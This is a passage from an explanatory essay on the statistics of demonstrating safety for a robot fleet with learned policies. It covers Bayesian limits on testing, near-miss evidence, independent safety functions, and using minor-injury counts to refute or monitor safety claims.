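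Records from other robots could supply data on severe injuries, but engineers would have to discount those records for the differences between robots. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an idea of how large such a discount can be. In its example, a self-driving vehicle moves to a milder area, where adverse conditions make up 9% of scenarios instead of 14%, and 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area replace only about 120 in the new one.

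### The limits of a clean record

The difficulty of proving safety by testing is much older than learned policies. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, were concerned with requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in airliners. The robot target is a hundred times less demanding. They showed that if an observer starts with no information about a system's failure rate and it then runs for a time $t_0$ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time $t$ is

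$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 2 million clean hours, the fleet would have only an even chance of another 2 million clean hours. For an even chance of 10 million more, it would first need 10 million clean hours.

Better evidence before the test can help, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it has to be nearly as strong as the claim itself. If a company wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can only test for a thousand, it essentially has to believe it has that chance before testing starts. A good development process gives only limited support. If a company's ten previous robots all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12, assuming it resembles the old ones.

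Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In one set of large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The robot fleet would meet any one such fault about once in 22 years, but if its software had 100 of them, the fleet would have four or five failures a year. Fixing one of them would cut that rate by only about 1%.

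In a 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their message was still valid. They also corrected the common misreading that they had claimed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

#### Conservative Bayesian inference

Since the prior matters so much, an evaluator should state only as much of it as the evidence justifies. This is the idea behind *conservative Bayesian inference*, a method that researchers first developed for conventional safety-critical software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended it to driverless cars, whose records may include a few failures. The evaluator makes a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is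 below $\varepsilon$". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. For a clean record, this worst prior puts the 90% at $\varepsilon$ and the remaining 10% just above the claimed bound $p$. With prior confidence $\theta$, the confidence after $T$ clean hours is at least approximately

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T} + (1-\theta)e^{-pT}}$$

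In their example, a car company wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The RAND Corporation's classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. If the company is already 90% confident that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, it needs 69 million, but if it is only 10% confident of this, it needs 476 million.

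The same formula applies to the robot fleet. Here $p$ is the target, and $\varepsilon$ is a rate a hundred times lower.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is a hundredth of the target | Clean hours for 95% confidence in the target | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 million | 26 years |
| 50% | 30 million | 15 years |
| 90% | 7.5 million | just under 4 years |
| 94% | 2 million | 1 year |

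A maker that wants to finish in one year therefore has to be 94% confident before it starts, and the clean year adds one percentage point. The maker can still use the method to work out how strong the evidence from design and engineering has to be. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to justify strong enough prior beliefs for driverless cars.

A single severe event greatly increases the testing needed to support a safety claim. In one example with one death, an ordinary Bayesian calculation requires 1.15 billion miles of testing, and a conservative one requires 3.88 billion.

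#### Using near misses in the calculation

*CUBICS* (2026), on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, lists near misses among the evidence that evaluators want to use to build confidence in a safety claim. The closest worked example is for an underwater robot that turns valves. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) describes the robot's missions as moves between normal states, unsafe states such as muddy water, and failures, some of them catastrophic. Each time the robot enters an unsafe state and leaves it without a catastrophe, the estimated chance of catastrophe from that state falls. In simulation, the conservative estimate after 49 missions was 3.2 in 100,000, compared with a true value of 1 in 100,000.

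This chance is the conditional severity of a near miss. If the evaluator is $\theta$ confident that incidents of a given kind can never end in severe harm, and sees $n$ of them without any, the average estimate of conditional severity is at most

$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta\,(n+1)}\left(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\right)^{n}$$

With 200 minor injuries and 90% confidence, the ratio of severe to minor injuries is about 1 in 4,900. At 100 minor injuries per million hours, that gives 0.02 severe injuries per million hours. This is a fifth of the target and looks like an excellent result.

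However, the number of minor injuries cancels out. Their rate is $n/T$ and the bound on conditional severity shrinks roughly as $1/n$, so the product is about $0.37(1-\theta)/(\theta T)$. A fleet with 2,000 minor injuries would get the same result as one with 200 in the same hours. The result depends on the number of hours without a severe injury and the prior confidence. At 50% confidence it is 0.18 severe injuries per million hours, nearly twice the target. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common alternative that starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely. Applied to conditional severity, it gives 1 in 202, which implies 0.5 severe injuries per million hours, five times the target. These are average estimates, so a 95% upper bound would be higher.

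Counting minor injuries reduces the testing needed only when the ratio of severe to minor injuries is known from another source. If a fleet has never caused a severe injury, its own records aren't enough to estimate that ratio.

### What could shrink the severe-only term?

Since clean hours accumulate slowly, the maker needs evidence that rules out severe-only causes in advance, or at least makes them less likely.

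**Limits on force and speed** give the most direct evidence. If an arm's motors are too weak to crush a hand against a table, no command from the learned policy can make the arm do it. Engineers can verify the limit on a test bench, and retraining the policy doesn't change it. This evidence covers only harm that needs force or speed, so the term for severe-only causes would still include handing uncut blueberries to an infant or delivering drain cleaner instead of syrup. If the limit is set in software, engineers also need evidence that the software works.

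**Independent safety functions** can keep a dangerous command from reaching the motors. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making safety monitors as independent as possible of the main control system, and Zhao and colleagues count simple safety subsystems without machine learning among the best sources of prior confidence. The international standard IEC 61508 grades such functions by their probability of failing on demand. According to *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023), functions at its second level may fail between once in 1,000 demands and once in 100.

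Even a limiter at the modest second level can keep the example fleet well below its limit of 0.2 severe injuries a year. The fleet demands too much speed 2,000 times a year, and the limiter would let through between 2 and 20 of those fast movements. If one fast movement in 5,000 causes severe harm, as in the earlier example of a swing in a room that is usually empty, that is at most 0.004 severe injuries a year. This result depends on the limiter not failing for the same reason that the policy misbehaves. Littlewood and Strigini also cite British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, under which nobody could assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

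A safety function's log has to record which kind of failure occurred. A limiter might stop the robot unnecessarily, which is a nuisance, or miss a dangerous movement, in which case someone may lose a hand. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) analyses a monitor with these two kinds of failure. Until the monitor fails, it makes no difference whether the evaluator can tell the two kinds apart. After one failure, an evaluator who knows only that something failed can regain 95% confidence with enough further successes, but one with the same prior beliefs who knows which kind of failure occurred never does. Treating all failures alike can therefore make a safety claim too optimistic, even when the calculation is meant to be cautious.

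With **a targeted search in simulation**, engineers can look for severe-only causes directly, for example by freezing cameras or putting a person under the robot. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that their robot has a severe-only cause that would put it over the target, and that otherwise its rate is a hundredth of the target. If they run a search that would find 90% of such causes and it finds nothing, the probability of a hidden cause falls to 9%. The clean hours required fall from 30 million to 6.5 million, or from 15 years to a little over three.

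The gain depends on the assumption that the search catches nine in ten faults. To check this, a separate team could plant known faults in the software and see how many the search finds. If it finds all of 29 planted faults, the engineers can be 95% confident that it catches at least nine in ten faults of the planted kinds, but the faults that matter most are probably ones nobody thought to plant. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a similar point about simulated testing, which removes the shortage of test hours but makes confidence depend on whether the simulator and its rules for recognising a failure are correct.

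### Minor injuries can refute a safety claim

Showing that a fleet is dangerous takes fewer assumptions than showing that it is safe. Since $u$ can't be negative, the rate of severe harm is at least $m/\rho$. If the ratio is at most 3,000, a fleet with more than 300 minor injuries per million hours misses the target even if it has no severe-only causes. Showing that a fleet is safe requires both a lower limit on the ratio and an upper limit on $u$.

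For the fleet of 500 and a ratio between 300 and 3,000, a year's count leads to one of three conclusions, after allowing for chance:

| Minor injuries in a year | What they show |
|---|---|
| 47 or fewer | Severe harm from shared causes is below the target, but severe-only causes remain open |
| 48 to 641 | Nothing certain either way |
| 642 or more | The fleet misses the target |

A refutation can also be much quicker than a demonstration, which takes this fleet 15 clean years. If the robots caused 1,000 minor injuries per million hours, the engineers would expect four in the first 4,000 hours, which is one working day for the fleet. Four injuries in that time would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 300 per million hours.

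The upper limit on the ratio must come from records that count injuries the same way. Otherwise, engineers may reject a safe robot.

Engineers can detect deterioration without knowing the ratio's value. The fleet averages about 17 minor injuries a month. If the engineers investigate whenever a month has 30 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 40 years. If a software update doubles the rate, they have about a 74% chance of catching it in the first month. Severe injuries are far too rare for this, since a doubling from one to two every five years could go unnoticed for decades.

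Zhao and colleagues' method for the underwater robot provides another kind of alarm. It gives each probability a range instead of a single value, and the range widens when new data conflict with earlier data. If the robot suddenly leaves muddy water much more often than before, for example, the wider range is a reason to find out what has changed.

An alarm of this kind can't show that an update is safe. Zhao and colleagues fitted several statistical models to 528 occasions in 51 months of road testing when control passed from Waymo's software to a human driver. They estimated that the next handover would come after a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They recommend using such forecasts to plan tests but not to decide whether a car is safe enough, because an update could make failures far more common and the models would not reflect this until the next failure.

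**Comparing versions** works for a similar reason. If two versions have the same severity ratio, it cancels out when the engineers divide one estimate by the other. Suppose each version runs on half the fleet for a year, and the old one causes 100 minor injuries and the new one 70. Severe harm from shared causes has probably fallen by 5% to 48%, whether the ratio is 300 or 3,000. If half of all severe harm comes from severe-only causes that the update didn't touch, the total has fallen by only half as much. If the update removed mostly light bumps, the ratio has changed, and the engineers have to compare the versions separately for each cause.
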